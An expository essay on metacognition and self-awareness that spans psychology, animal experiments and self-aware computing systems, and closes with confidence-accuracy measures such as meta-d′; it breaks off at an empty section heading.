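# Self-awareness as metacognition: how an artificial agent can know about its own knowledge, and what a further level adds

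## Knowing about knowing and the levels of self-awareness

Metacognition is the knowledge and regulation of one's own cognitive processes and states. A student who stops revising because the material seems to have stuck relies on it, and so does a witness who declines to name a face that looks only vaguely familiar. Psychologists have studied it under that name since the 1970s, mostly in connection with memory and learning. Self-awareness is an older and wider subject. In psychology it means the capacity to direct attention to oneself, and in computing it means a system's ability to obtain knowledge about itself and its situation. Engineers want this ability in software that has to run without constant human management, and some of them have proposed that the highest levels of self-awareness amount to metacognition. If they are right, a program that knows how its own awareness works has the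 same kind of ability as a person who can tell a solid memory from a guess.

Suppose an agent has stored the fact that ethanol boils at 78 degrees Celsius and gives that figure when asked. If someone asks for the boiling point of a liquid it has no record of, it may still give a number, because nothing in it indicates whether it has a record.

A second agent stores the same fact and also knows that it has stored it. It can tell whether searching its records is worthwhile before it starts, and if the fact is missing, it can decline to answer or look it up elsewhere. A third agent also knows how reliable its sense of knowing is. For example, it may have been right nine times in ten when it thought it knew a boiling point, but only six times in ten when it thought it knew a date. It can then trust its sense of knowing in chemistry and double-check it in history.

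All three agents know when ethanol boils. The second also knows something about its knowledge state, meaning what it knows, believes or is unsure of at a given time, and the third knows how far to trust that knowledge. It is easy to see why the second agent does better than the first, but less clear how much the third gains over the second, or why either should count as self-aware, since the second strictly needs only a signal that separates facts it has recorded from facts it hasn't.

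### What "knowing about knowing" includes

Metacognition is usually defined in short as "knowing about knowing", which Koriat (2015) gives as the general definition in *Metacognition*. Metcalfe and Shimamura used the phrase in the title of their 1994 edited book, *Metacognition: Knowing about Knowing*, and J. P. Van Overschelde gave the same title to a chapter of the 2008 *Handbook of Metamemory and Memory*. The 1994 book reached computer science, where Lewis, Chandra and colleagues cite it for their definition in *A Survey of Self-Awareness and Its Application in Computing Systems* (2011).

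Taken literally, "knowing about knowing" covers only knowledge, so an agent that knew exactly what it knew but never acted on it would qualify. Van Overschelde's account goes further than the chapter's title. It describes a higher level that acquires information from a lower level and sends information back, "thereby changing" the lower level. Dunlosky and Bjork (2008) quote this passage in *The Integrated Nature of Metamemory and Memory*, their introduction to the handbook. They similarly define metamemory, the branch of metacognition that deals with memory, as people's knowledge, monitoring and control of their own learning and remembering.

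John Flavell, the developmental psychologist who brought the term metacognition into use, defined it in 1978 as "knowledge that takes as its object or regulates any aspect of any cognitive endeavor". This definition includes both knowledge about thinking and knowledge that steers thinking. A year later he defined metacognition more narrowly as "knowledge and cognition of cognitive phenomena". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes this definition along with Flavell's examples of such phenomena: attention, memory, problem-solving, and various types of self-control. Self-control is now one of the things a person knows about. Few psychologists have followed this narrower reading. *Metacognition in psychology*, by Norman, Pfuhl and colleagues, takes from Flavell a division into knowledge, experiences (such as the feeling that a name is on the tip of the tongue) and regulation.

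Flavell's definitions of metacognition also cover more than "knowing about knowing". They include noticing that one's attention has drifted, though drifting attention is hardly knowledge. The phrase also implies that metacognitive judgments are accurate, since strictly speaking nobody can know a falsehood. Yet people are often sure that they know a name and then fail to produce it, and experimenters measure mistaken judgments like these as well as correct ones. The broad definition, knowledge plus regulation, therefore fits the research better, provided "knowledge" includes estimates that may be wrong.

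### Two levels, a model and two flows of information

*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) gives the most influential explanation of how something could know about its own knowing, using a framework built on three principles.

Nelson and Narens begin by splitting cognitive processes into two or more levels. The object level does the task, such as learning a list of words or searching for a name, and the meta level deals with the object level. They took this vocabulary from the mathematician Hilbert's "metamathematics" and the philosopher Carnap's "metalanguage". Their second principle is that the meta level contains a dynamic model of the object level, something like a running simulation of it. They base this on Conant and Ashby's 1970 demonstration that a system needs such a model to steer a changing process from a given state to a goal state. Dunlosky and Bjork remark that researchers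 had largely neglected this part of the framework. Van Overschelde named the model the "meta-model" and suggested that it may be essential to people's decisions about how to study and how to search their memories.

The remaining principle defines two relations by the direction in which information travels. In monitoring, information passes up from the object level and updates the model. In control, information passes down and starts, continues or stops an activity at the object level, or replaces the process with another. Nelson and Narens compare control to speaking into a telephone handset and monitoring to listening through it. A speaker learns nothing about the other end by speaking, and a system with control alone would likewise act without information about its object level.

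The relation is also asymmetric in that the meta level has a model of the object level, but not the reverse. Nelson and Narens exclude a mechanism that issues commands but gets no feedback. They also exclude one that, like a spy, has information about a system but no power over it, as with a time traveller who may watch history but not change it. Two department chairmen who discuss their departments don't qualify either, because each informs the other but neither is above the other. These exclusions make the framework stricter than "knowing about knowing", since the spy has knowledge of the system but still doesn't qualify.

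Their main example is a student preparing for an examination. The student first decides how well each item must be learned to be remembered until the test, a standard they call the norm of study, and sets it higher if the delay will be long. After each attempt, the student judges how well the item has been learned. If the judgment falls short of the norm, the student allots more time, picks a strategy from a mental library, and tries again. The library holds an estimate of how quickly each strategy works on each kind of item. Once the judgment reaches the norm, the student stops studying that item. The judgment is monitoring, and the decisions about time, strategy and stopping are control.

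Such a loop can run smoothly even when its input is wrong. In an experiment by Nelson and Leonesio that the 1990 chapter describes, people were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would get everything right on the test. They later recalled 49 per cent. Either they overestimated what they had learned or they gave up before meeting the standard, and Nelson and Narens say that the role of motivation needs more work. For this reason they refuse to treat introspection as a clear view of the mind. They compare it to a telescope being examined by someone who wants to know what it gets right and where it distorts. The distortions matter because people act on their introspective judgments.

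A student who had learned that they tend to be right only about half the time when they feel "sure" would keep studying. This student resembles the third agent, which knows how reliable its own registering is. The framework allows for such a student but does not describe one. Nelson and Narens note that their scheme could extend beyond two levels, but that they did not need it to. The third agent may not need another level either. The strategy library already holds estimates of how well different learning methods work. An estimate of how well one's own judgments work could be another entry in the same model, or it could require a separate process that monitors the first meta level as that level monitors memory. Behaviour alone may not be enough to tell the two designs apart.

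### Kinds of self, and levels of awareness

The three principles do not mention a self. Researchers on self-awareness start instead with an organism that can attend to itself, and study the forms this attention takes.

Alain Morin, a psychologist, defines self-awareness as "the capacity to become the object of one's own attention". On this account, a self-aware organism is awake, knows that it is awake, and knows that it is having particular mental events. The field has no shared scale for self-awareness. In *Levels of consciousness and self-awareness* (2004), Morin compared nine neurocognitive models and complained that theorists kept adding levels without reference to one another's work. The two features that stood out were whether the organism perceives itself in time and how complex its self-representations are. Morin then added others, including how often the organism attends to itself,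 how much information it has about itself, and how accurate that information is. Accuracy deserves its own place because a person can have an elaborate but mostly wrong picture of their own character.

Ulric Neisser, a founder of cognitive psychology, held instead that self-knowledge rests on several kinds of information, so different that each in effect establishes a different self. People directly perceive the ecological self, which is located in physical surroundings, and the interpersonal self, which engages with someone else through signals of emotional rapport. The extended self rests on memory and anticipation. The private self appears when children discover that nobody else shares their experiences. The conceptual self draws on a network of socially based assumptions about people in general and oneself in particular.

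In the 2011 survey, computer scientists Lewis and colleagues present Neisser's five kinds of self as levels, from a minimal ecological self that only responds to stimuli up to a conceptual self that reasons about an abstract symbol of itself. *Architectural Aspects of Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Computing Systems* (Lewis, Chandra and colleagues, 2015) sets out five levels for machines and pairs each with one of Neisser's selves.

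| Computing level | What the system can come to know | Neisser's counterpart | An example in Neisser's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus awareness | The events now acting on it, to which it can respond | Ecological self | I am here, doing this |
| Interaction awareness | That these events and its own actions form exchanges with other systems and with its surroundings | Interpersonal self | I am one of the people in this conversation |
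| Time awareness | What has happened and what is likely to happen | Extended self | I had those experiences and I keep these routines |
| Goal awareness | Its current goals, preferences and constraints | Private self | Only I can feel this pain |
| Meta-self-awareness | Its own levels of awareness and how it exercises them | Conceptual self | I am a father; I am intelligent |

Lewis and colleagues emphasize coming to know, so they do not count a system as self-aware if it has a fixed set of facts about itself and no means of updating them. They regard its knowledge as the work of whoever programmed it. Chen, Faniyi and colleagues (2014) make a similar distinction for goals in *The Handbook of Engineering Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Systems*. A thermostat is designed with a goal, but it is not goal-aware because it cannot reason about that goal.

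The levels are numbered, but a system can have a higher level without having all the lower ones. Chen and colleagues require stimulus awareness for every other level and otherwise let designers pick the levels that an application needs. They define the top level as knowledge of whatever levels a system has. A very simple system that responds to events and knows how it does so would therefore seem to qualify, even without any sense of time or of its goals.

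The match with psychology is close in the upper rows of the table and loose in the lower ones. Feeling a pain that nobody else can feel is not much like having access to one's objectives. The table also pairs the conceptual self with meta-self-awareness, but knowing that one is a father is even less like knowing how one's own awareness works. Lewis and colleagues admit that some of their translations aim only at the spirit of the original. Psychologists also distinguish "objective" self-awareness, in which attention turns on oneself, from a "subjective" kind. The 2011 survey pairs the objective kind with private self-awareness, which concerns internal matters, while the 2015 article pairs it with public self-awareness, which concerns one's place in the world. So a shared label is weak evidence that psychologists and engineers mean the same ability.

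### Three senses of meta-self-awareness

The label that matters most is the one on the top level, and writers have used it for at least three abilities.

For Morin, meta-self-awareness is awareness that one is self-aware. Lewis and colleagues illustrate it in the survey with an organism that is aware of being angry about something, or of having felt emotional lately. In *AI Awareness*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) use hunger to distinguish ordinary self-awareness from this further level. Someone who has not eaten for a long time feels stomach cramps, which is ordinary self-awareness. The person then attends to the feeling of hunger itself and represents it as a feeling. Philosophers call this a metarepresentation, a representation of a mental state as a mental state.

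Engineers usually use "meta-self-awareness" to mean knowledge of how one's own awareness works. Chen and colleagues count a node (their word for one unit of a larger system) as meta-self-aware if it knows which levels of awareness it has and how elaborately it is running each one. A meta-self-aware forecasting program would know that it predicts demand from the past hour's data with a method that needs little computation, and how much computation a better method would need.

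The same authors add the ability to change those processes. The program might switch from a method that uses few resources to one that uses more, or stop forecasting when the forecasts are no longer useful enough to justify making them. Engineers have tried this in camera networks and cloud computing.

Each ability can occur without the others. Most people know that they are self-aware but cannot explain how their self-awareness works. Like Nelson and Narens's spy, a diagnostic log that records how well each of a program's predictors is doing provides knowledge of the program's workings but cannot alter them. A timer that switches off a program's memory every night alters the program's awareness but holds no information about it.

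Lewis and colleagues combine the second and third abilities, which fits awkwardly with their own terms. In the survey, they deliberately separate self-awareness, which is having knowledge, from self-expression, which is choosing actions based on that knowledge. By that distinction, deciding to switch off an awareness process looks like self-expression directed at the agent itself, but in 2015 they described it under meta-self-awareness.

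The engineers' two senses fit Nelson and Narens's model well. Knowing how well one's awareness processes are working corresponds to monitoring and to the model that monitoring keeps up to date, and changing those processes corresponds to control. Morin's sense fits less well. Awareness that one is self-aware is cognition about a cognitive phenomenon, so it passes Flavell's 1979 test, but it gives a meta level very little information it can use. For example, merely knowing that one can attend to oneself does not help one study better.

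A system with one step of self-knowledge and a system with two could both satisfy the engineers' definition of meta-self-awareness, because the computing levels group knowledge of the surroundings with knowledge of the system itself. Suppose that a program forecasts traffic and tracks how good its forecasts are. The forecasts are about the outside world, so this is an ordinary case of two levels, and the program resembles the second agent. A program that tracks its own uncertainty, and also how well it does so, resembles the third agent.

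### The claim, and two ways it could fail

Lewis and colleagues connect the two literatures in one sentence of their 2011 survey. They write that the higher levels of self-awareness, including meta-self-awareness, "can also be viewed as meta-cognition", which they define as knowing about knowing. They then turn to the computer scientist Michael Cox, for whom being aware of oneself means using information about oneself to generate goals, beyond merely possessing it. Cox also likens metacognition to algorithm selection, the problem of choosing the most efficient procedure from a set. So although the survey's definition mentions only knowledge, Lewis and colleagues' idea of metacognition includes regulation.

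Saying that higher self-awareness "can be viewed as" metacognition is a modest claim that goes in only one direction. Equating the two also requires the reverse claim, that anything with metacognition must have a high level of self-awareness, and each claim can fail in a different way.

The reverse direction fails if an agent can monitor and control its thinking with no concept of itself. The three principles seem to allow this, because the meta level's model of a process need not include the information that the process is the agent's own. An agent might search longer when retrieval feels hard and give up when it feels hopeless. Regulating one's thinking by signals such as ease or uncertainty, without forming beliefs about one's mind, is called procedural metacognition. Psychologists dispute whether it counts as metacognition without such beliefs. If it does, an agent can have metacognition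 at levels well below the top of any scale of self-awareness.

The survey's own claim fails if some higher forms of self-awareness are not about knowledge or thinking. Li and colleagues list what psychologists include in self-awareness: a sense of agency, ownership of one's body, recognition of oneself, perception of inner bodily states such as hunger, memory of one's own life, and knowledge of where one's knowledge ends. Only the last is plainly knowing about knowing. Defenders of the survey can reply that its claim covers only the higher levels, and that feeling one's own limbs is a lower one. This reply works for bodily awareness but less well for social roles, because knowing oneself as a father or a believer in souls belongs to Neisser's conceptual self, which the survey puts at the top.

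Ant colonies are another difficulty for explaining self-awareness with Nelson and Narens's framework. Lewis and colleagues, following the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, allow that a colony or an immune system can be self-aware as a whole even though no part of it has an overview. Information about the global state builds up statistically and feeds back to the parts. Such a colony has a kind of monitoring and control, but no separate meta level where one could locate a model.

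Li and colleagues treat metacognition and self-awareness as related but distinct, partly on the basis of brain imaging studies. In their reading, self-awareness is associated with the medial prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex and with regions further back along the midline, while metacognition is associated with the lateral frontopolar cortex and the dorsal anterior cingulate. The division isn't clean, because the anterior cingulate is on both lists and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science assigns predictive judgments such as the feeling of knowing partly to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which also lies on the midline. Li and colleagues also give two accounts of which ability depends on the other. They describe metacognition as giving rise to self-awareness, but a few pages later they describe self-awareness as supplying the information that metacognition requires.

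Particular agents offer a better test than brain maps and definitions, which will probably not settle the matter. Researchers can find out what a given agent monitors, what it can revise as a result, and whether the revision depends on its having a concept of itself. To find out what the extra level adds, they need to compare the agent with another that has the same task and the same stored facts and lacks only that level.

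## People and monkeys that judge their own memory

Experimenters can test a subject's memory directly and compare the result with the subject's own judgment of it. Joseph Hart did this with people in 1965, and Robert Hampton did it with rhesus monkeys in 2001. Monkeys cannot describe their memories, and few researchers think they understand that they have minds. If they can still tell whether they remember something, this kind of metacognition may not require a concept of self.

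### The feeling of knowing

The feeling of knowing is the sense of knowing something you cannot currently recall, and Hart wanted to find out how reliable it is. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) describe Hart's procedure in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*. Participants tried to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each question they failed, they predicted whether they would recognize the right answer. They then took a multiple-choice test on the same questions, with Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter as the options for the planet question. Recognition is usually easier than recall, so the test could reveal answers that participants had in memory but could not recall.

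*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) reported two such experiments, with 22 and 16 participants. In both, the feeling of knowing was a "relatively accurate" indicator of what people had stored. Hart thought such a signal helps a fallible memory work efficiently.

Dozens of later experiments found the same accuracy, well above chance but far from perfect. Nelson and colleagues asked 32 students to rank questions they had failed by how likely they were to recognize the answers. The researchers measured accuracy with gamma, a correlation that is 1 when the ranking always agrees with the test results and 0 when the two are unrelated. The average gamma was 0.29, which means that when a student recognized the answer to only one of two questions, the student had ranked that question higher about 65% of the time, ties aside.

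Part of the error comes from the test, because people sometimes get the right answer by guessing or by eliminating the other options, which has little to do with what they felt they knew. The true accuracy of the feeling is therefore probably somewhat higher than 0.29.

Nelson and colleagues also found that when people gave no answer, they had searched longer before giving up if their feeling of knowing was strong. The feeling may control how long people search, but a longer search may also strengthen the feeling by turning up more hints that the answer is there.

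### Direct access or inference from cues

Hart proposed that an internal monitor checks whether an answer is stored in memory, even when the person cannot retrieve it. Koriat, in *Metacognition and Consciousness*, calls this the direct-access view and sees two merits in it. It explains why the feeling of knowing tends to be right, since the monitor examines the same memory trace that recognition later depends on. It also fits the experience of having a name on the tip of one's tongue, in which people seem to sense the name itself.

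Alternatively, people may infer that they know something from cues that usually accompany knowing it, and notice only the resulting feeling. If so, an experimenter should be able to strengthen the feeling without adding anything to memory.

*Why Students Think They Understand—When They Don't*, an article from the American teachers' union AFT, describes how Lynne Reder made certain words familiar to people by showing them the words before a set of trivia questions. One question asked for the golf term for a score of one under par on a hole. People who had recently seen a question's key words were likely to say they knew the answer, whether or not they could give it. Reder and a colleague found something similar with arithmetic. The more often people had seen the parts of a problem, the more often they judged that they could retrieve its answer from memory, even when it was not there.

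Besides familiarity, people judge their memory by how much they can recall. In a 1993 experiment, Koriat had people study strings of letters and then recall as many letters as they could. The more letters they produced, the more confident they were of recognizing the whole string later, and wrong letters raised their confidence as much as right ones. Other researchers induced tip-of-the-tongue states by asking questions that had no answer, such as what an invented animal is called. Direct access to a memory trace cannot explain these states, because no trace of an answer exists.

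Koriat explains the accuracy of the feeling of knowing by arguing that about 90 per cent of what comes to mind spontaneously is correct, so the amount that comes to mind is normally a good sign of knowledge. The feeling should then fail on questions that bring mostly wrong answers to mind. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, tested this by sorting questions according to how many answers they elicited and how many of those were right. The feeling grew stronger with the number of answers, regardless of whether people later recognized the correct one. How well it predicted recognition varied greatly with the share of answers that were right.

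Not every result fits this account. Schreiber and Nelson found that the feeling of knowing gets weaker when a cue is linked to many neighbouring concepts, which suggests that competition between possible answers also matters. Some psychologists still defend direct access, but the experiments with familiar words and invented animals make it hard to believe that direct access fully explains the feeling.

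Besides cues about how a search is going, people use their beliefs about themselves to judge their memory and ability. Ehrlinger and Dunning gave two groups the same test. They told one group that it measured abstract reasoning, a skill on which the participants had rated themselves highly, and the other that it measured computer programming. The groups did equally well, but the first gave higher estimates of its scores. These participants relied on a concept of self, which misled them. The participants in Koriat's experiment with letters could judge their memory without any opinion of themselves.

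### Monkeys that can decline a test

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, replaced the spoken prediction with a choice. Two monkeys saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick it out from among others. Hampton lengthened the wait until they scored between chance and perfection, so that they remembered on some trials and forgot on others. On two-thirds of the trials, after the wait but before the test pictures appeared, the monkey could choose whether to take the test. It received a favourite food if it took the test and answered correctly, or a less attractive food for certain if it declined. On the remaining third, it had to take the test.

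The forced tests show how the same monkey performs when it cannot act on a judgment about its memory. A monkey that declined at random would do equally well on chosen and forced tests. Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose, so they must have declined more often when they had forgotten. Declining let them take the guaranteed food instead of a test they would probably have failed.

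The difference in accuracy alone does not prove that the monkeys consulted their memory. If some pictures were hard to remember, a monkey could learn to decline the test whenever it had seen one of them, and this would also make it more accurate on the tests it chose to take. Hampton used new pictures every day, which makes such learning difficult. He also ran trials without a picture at the start, so the monkey had nothing to remember, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined those tests. They also declined more often when the wait between picture and test was longer.

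*Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, a 2009 review by Hampton, lists three other explanations that an experiment must rule out before anyone can conclude that an animal monitors its own mind. The animal may be reacting to a sight or sound that marks a trial as difficult, or to its own hesitation, which an onlooker could also observe. If the option to decline appears alongside the test, the animal may also decline because its tendency to make any other response is weaker. Hampton applied this list to the first published study of animal metacognition, in which a dolphin had to tell a tone of 2,100 hertz from lower ones and could press a third paddle to get an easy trial instead. The dolphin used that paddle mostly for tones just below 2,100 hertz. All three explanations are possible because the difficult tones were always in the same range and the three paddles were available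 together.

The 2001 experiment handles the same alternative explanations much better. The monkeys decided before the test appeared, so they could not have hesitated over it, and no other response competed with declining. Hampton also considered whether a monkey might recognize from its posture or alertness that it had not been paying attention. The trials without a picture count against this, because the monkey's attentiveness would have to depend on whether a picture appeared. He still concluded only tentatively in favour of introspection, because the argument works by elimination and nobody can be sure of having listed every alternative.

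Introspection in this sense can be very simple. Hampton describes three forms it might take in monkeys. The monkey might recall the episode in which it saw the picture, call up the picture and judge how vivid it is, or, most simply, detect that a memory is present without learning anything about its content. Any of the three would let the monkey decline at the right times, and the simplest doesn't require it to think "I remember". The second agent in the boiling-point example would need only this simplest form.

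Animals can use such a signal for more than declining a test. In an experiment by Brown, Basile and colleagues, monkeys could look at the original picture again before the test, and doing so improved their accuracy when their memory was poor. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, found that monkeys also decline difficult questions about the order in which things happened. Detecting that a memory is present would not be enough for that. Pigeons can learn the underlying memory tasks but have not reliably passed tests like these. Remembering something and knowing that one remembers it therefore seem to be separate abilities.

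### Learning what pays

Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, argued that simple reinforcement learning, in which an animal comes to repeat whatever has been rewarded, can explain why monkeys avoid difficult trials. He examined perceptual tasks, such as judging whether a pattern of dots is sparse or dense.

Suppose that a right answer earns the monkey 1 unit, a wrong answer loses 1 because a time-out follows, and declining always earns 0.2. For a clearly sparse pattern, answering "sparse" earns nearly 1 on average. For a borderline pattern, where the monkey is right half the time, answering earns 0 on average, so declining is better. Answering is better than declining only if the monkey is right more than 60 per cent of the time. The monkey can learn from experience what each response has earned at each density of dots, and choose accordingly, without knowing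 any of this or noticing that it is unsure. In *Metacognition in animals*, Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti had already used familiar learning principles to build a model that reproduced much of the published behaviour.

Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, tried to prevent this kind of learning by delaying the rewards. Monkeys and people completed a whole block of trials before receiving rearranged, summary feedback, so they could not easily connect a reward with a particular pattern. Both still declined the most difficult trials. But Le Pelley found in simulations that a simple learning model could also produce this result, so delaying the feedback was not enough to rule out such learning.

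The learning account less easily explains why animals know when to decline in a new task. Learning the value of declining medium-density dots does not help a monkey that has to remember photographs. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, found that six monkeys carried the decline response over to several new kinds of test. In an experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace, monkeys bet tokens on answers they had just given, before learning whether they were right. They bet more on correct answers, even after the task changed from perception to memory. They might still have learned to bet little after answering slowly, since slow answers are often wrong in both tasks. Hampton's monkeys could not have used this cue, because they chose whether to decline before answering.

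Kepecs and Mainen took a different approach with rats, which Proust (2019) describes in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*. The rats judged which odour was dominant in a mixture and then had to wait several seconds for a reward, but they could give up at any time and start a new trial. They waited longer after correct choices than after mistakes, even when the mixture was the same, so a fixed value attached to each mixture cannot explain the difference. About a fifth of the neurons recorded in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, predicted whether the choice was right, and their activity followed accuracy more closely than it followed expected reward.

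A rat might decide whether to give up based on a learned value attached to the smell as it perceived it on that occasion. The same mixture smells slightly different from one sniff to the next, and the rat is more likely to make a mistake when the mixture smells ambiguous. But a rat that has learned to give up when its own perception is ambiguous is already responding to the quality of that perception, so learning and monitoring are no longer competing explanations. Hampton similarly argues that an animal could learn to respond to the state of its own memory by the same rules by which it learns to respond to a light. Le Pelley's objection is strong against experiments in which an observer can see the difficulty from outside, but much weaker when the only available cue is internal.

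Most researchers now accept that some animals pass tests of metacognition. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024), a review of the field, finds strong evidence that rhesus monkeys can accurately monitor some of their memories, and Hampton (2019) concluded more firmly than before that some of this monitoring appears to be introspective. Monkeys also seem to make mistakes like those of Reder's participants. *Will Monkeys Wager Differently as a Function of Stimulus Fluency*, by Beran and Friedlein, describes an earlier experiment in which monkeys bet more on images that were easier to process, although they did not remember them any better. Monkeys that misjudge their memory in the same way as people are probably using some of the same cues.

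### Are feelings enough?

Philosophers disagree about what to call this ability. Peter Carruthers holds that metacognition requires metarepresentation, so an agent's uncertainty is metacognitive only if the agent judges that it is uncertain. He also holds that people learn what they think by interpreting themselves, not by observing their thoughts directly, and that they do this with much the same ability they use to work out what other people think. On his view, an animal or infant without that ability would have no metacognition, even if it declined tests sensibly.

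Joëlle Proust agrees that this kind of self-knowledge is inferred, but she thinks metacognition doesn't require it. In her account of procedural metacognition, which builds on Koriat's, unconscious cues such as processing speed produce a feeling of ease or difficulty, which the agent uses to decide whether to go on. The feeling amounts to "this is difficult" rather than "I am bad at this". The agent learns from past successes and failures how far to rely on the feeling.

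Carruthers explains the animals' behavior differently. He thinks they have a basic form of curiosity, an attitude whose content is a question, such as where the food is. Curiosity makes an animal look for information just as fear makes it run, and the animal doesn't have to represent its own ignorance to be curious. On this account, uncertainty is a bad feeling about possibly missing a reward, not about the quality of a memory.

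Proust replies that the rats' neurons tracked accuracy and not just expected reward. She adds that Carruthers has since accepted that information itself can be rewarding to animals, which will settle for less food to learn a few seconds early whether any is coming. She asks how a curious animal finds out that it lacks information. If it compares its uncertainty with a threshold before deciding whether to investigate, it is monitoring itself, and what Carruthers calls curiosity would be procedural metacognition.

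Young children begin to act on what they know well before they can reliably report it, so studying them is a way to separate the two abilities. In a study by Paulus, Proust and Sodian, children aged three and a half learned pairs of animals and objects, then rated their confidence on a row of five smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had forgotten, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had answered correctly.

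Goupil and Kouider tested infants of 12 and 18 months. An experimenter hid a toy in one of two boxes, and after a delay the infant pointed to a box and was allowed to search it. The toy was in a secret pocket out of the infant's reach, so the experimenters could measure how long each infant kept trying. Goupil and Kouider reasoned that if search time reflected only the strength of the infant's memory, with no monitoring, it should depend only on the delay. It also depended on whether the infant had pointed to the right box, in the way they expected if infants have some sense of how likely they are to be right. In a related study, 20-month-olds turned to a caregiver for help mainly when they could not remember where the toy was.

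Some evidence also supports Carruthers. Lyons and Ghetti found that children aged three to five declined tests and described their confidence in parallel ways, as one would expect if both depended on attributing mental states to oneself. But they had first taught the children to put their uncertainty into words. Bernard, Proust and Clément gave three-year-olds no such training, and the children declined the right trials regardless of how well they did on tests of understanding other people's false beliefs. These results are better evidence that monitoring doesn't depend on talking about the mind than that it requires no concept of mind at all, since some psychologists believe that infants understand beliefs without words.

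The philosopher Jennifer Nagel raised a different problem for Proust's side. A person standing upright constantly monitors and corrects small body movements, without any beliefs about doing so. If unconscious prediction and correction are enough for metacognition, keeping one's balance would seem to qualify. Carruthers similarly objects that the term would become trivial if it applied to every brain system that predicts and corrects its own activity.

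Proust and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguish metacognition from keeping one's balance in two ways. First, metacognition regulates activities whose goal is information, such as remembering or solving a problem, and balance has no such goal. Second, metacognition works through conscious feelings, which a person can act on or override, while the corrections that keep someone upright happen automatically.

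The first reply excludes balance, but not everything that worries Carruthers. The brain also automatically weighs sight against touch according to how reliable each is, and it does this to gain information. Proust needs the second reply to exclude this process, which makes her position harder to prove. She argues that monkeys and infants have conscious feelings of uncertainty because their behaviour and brains resemble those of human adults. That is reasonable evidence, but no experiment with a decline option directly tests whether the feelings are conscious. A safer criterion is whether the signal is available to the whole animal for several purposes. Rhesus monkeys can use what they detect about their memory to decline a test, place a bet or take another look, whereas a correction to posture serves only one purpose.

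### Monitoring without a concept of self

Carruthers and Proust disagree less about the monkeys than their terms suggest. Neither thinks a monkey must believe anything about its own mind to decline a test. They disagree over whether the monkey's uncertainty is about its memory or the food, and over whether to call the result metacognition. Hampton's trials without a picture bear on the first question, because the food on offer was the same as usual but the monkey's memory had changed. The broad definition of metacognition as knowledge plus regulation supports Proust on the second.

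If the monkeys have metacognition, then metacognition does not require a high level of self-awareness, and the two cannot be the same thing. The monkeys may still have a simpler kind of self-awareness. Proust distinguishes thoughts about oneself from experiences that matter to oneself, and she credits animals with the second. But to judge its memory, a monkey does not need to think of itself as having memories, let alone be aware of how its own awareness works. Dunlosky and Bjork more cautiously suggest that some primates may have preliminary forms of memory monitoring, which leads to much the same conclusion about the self.

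The monkeys' judgments about their memory help them choose among tests, but the experiments do not show that the monkeys can judge how good those judgments are. Proust describes how an animal could adjust its confidence without this further judgment. It would compare its present confidence with a running average of how earlier feelings of confidence turned out, and learn from the mismatch. The animal would gradually stop trusting a misleading feeling, even though it could not recognize or report that the feeling was unreliable.

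## People who judge their own confidence

Unlike monkeys, adult humans can say when they distrust their own confidence, so psychologists can ask them about it. In a typical experiment, a person decides which of two squares holds more dots (a first-order decision), says how confident they are (a second-order judgment), and then says how much they trust that confidence (a third-order judgment). The third agent in the boiling-point example, which trusts its sense of knowing in chemistry but double-checks it in history, relies on third-order judgments.

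To find out how well people judge their own confidence, experimenters first need to measure how accurate that confidence was. Confidence can be accurate in two ways.

### Calibration and sensitivity

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Ana reports 70 per cent confidence every time. Ben reports 90 per cent on half of the questions and gets 45 of those right. On the other half he reports 50 per cent and gets 25 right. Both average 70 per cent confidence, and both are perfectly calibrated, because their stated confidence matches how often they are right. But Ana is equally confident whether she is right or wrong, while Ben's confidence averages 76 per cent when he is right and 57 per cent when he is wrong. Only Ben has metacognitive sensitivity, which means being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

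If Ben had reported 100 and 60 per cent instead, he would have been overconfident by ten points but just as sensitive. People tend to be overconfident in this way in most domains, according to *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, a paper on the confidence of language models. Ben could correct his overconfidence by subtracting ten points from every rating, but no such rule would help Ana.

AUROC2 is one measure of sensitivity. If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, AUROC2 is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Ana scores 0.5, which is chance, and Ben scores 0.74. But AUROC2 also depends on how good someone is at the task, so a higher score need not mean better metacognition.

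Signal detection theory offers a way around this. It assumes that what a person sees produces internal evidence that varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, with one curve for each possible stimulus. The measure d′ ("d prime") is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. If someone answers "left" on 84 per cent of the trials where the left square has more dots, and on 16 per cent of the trials where the right square does, the two z values are 1 and −1, and d′ is 2.

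Meta-d′ puts confidence on the same scale as d′. An ideal observer would rate its confidence using all the evidence behind its decisions, and meta-d′ is the d′ this observer would need to produce the person's pattern of ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, so a person with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.5 has an M-ratio of 0.75. A ratio below 1 means that the ratings separate right from wrong less well than the evidence behind the decisions would allow. The ratio can also exceed 1, for instance when people notice a slip just after pressing the key. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) calls what the ratio measures metacognitive efficiency, to distinguish it from sensitivity.

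### Rating the ratings

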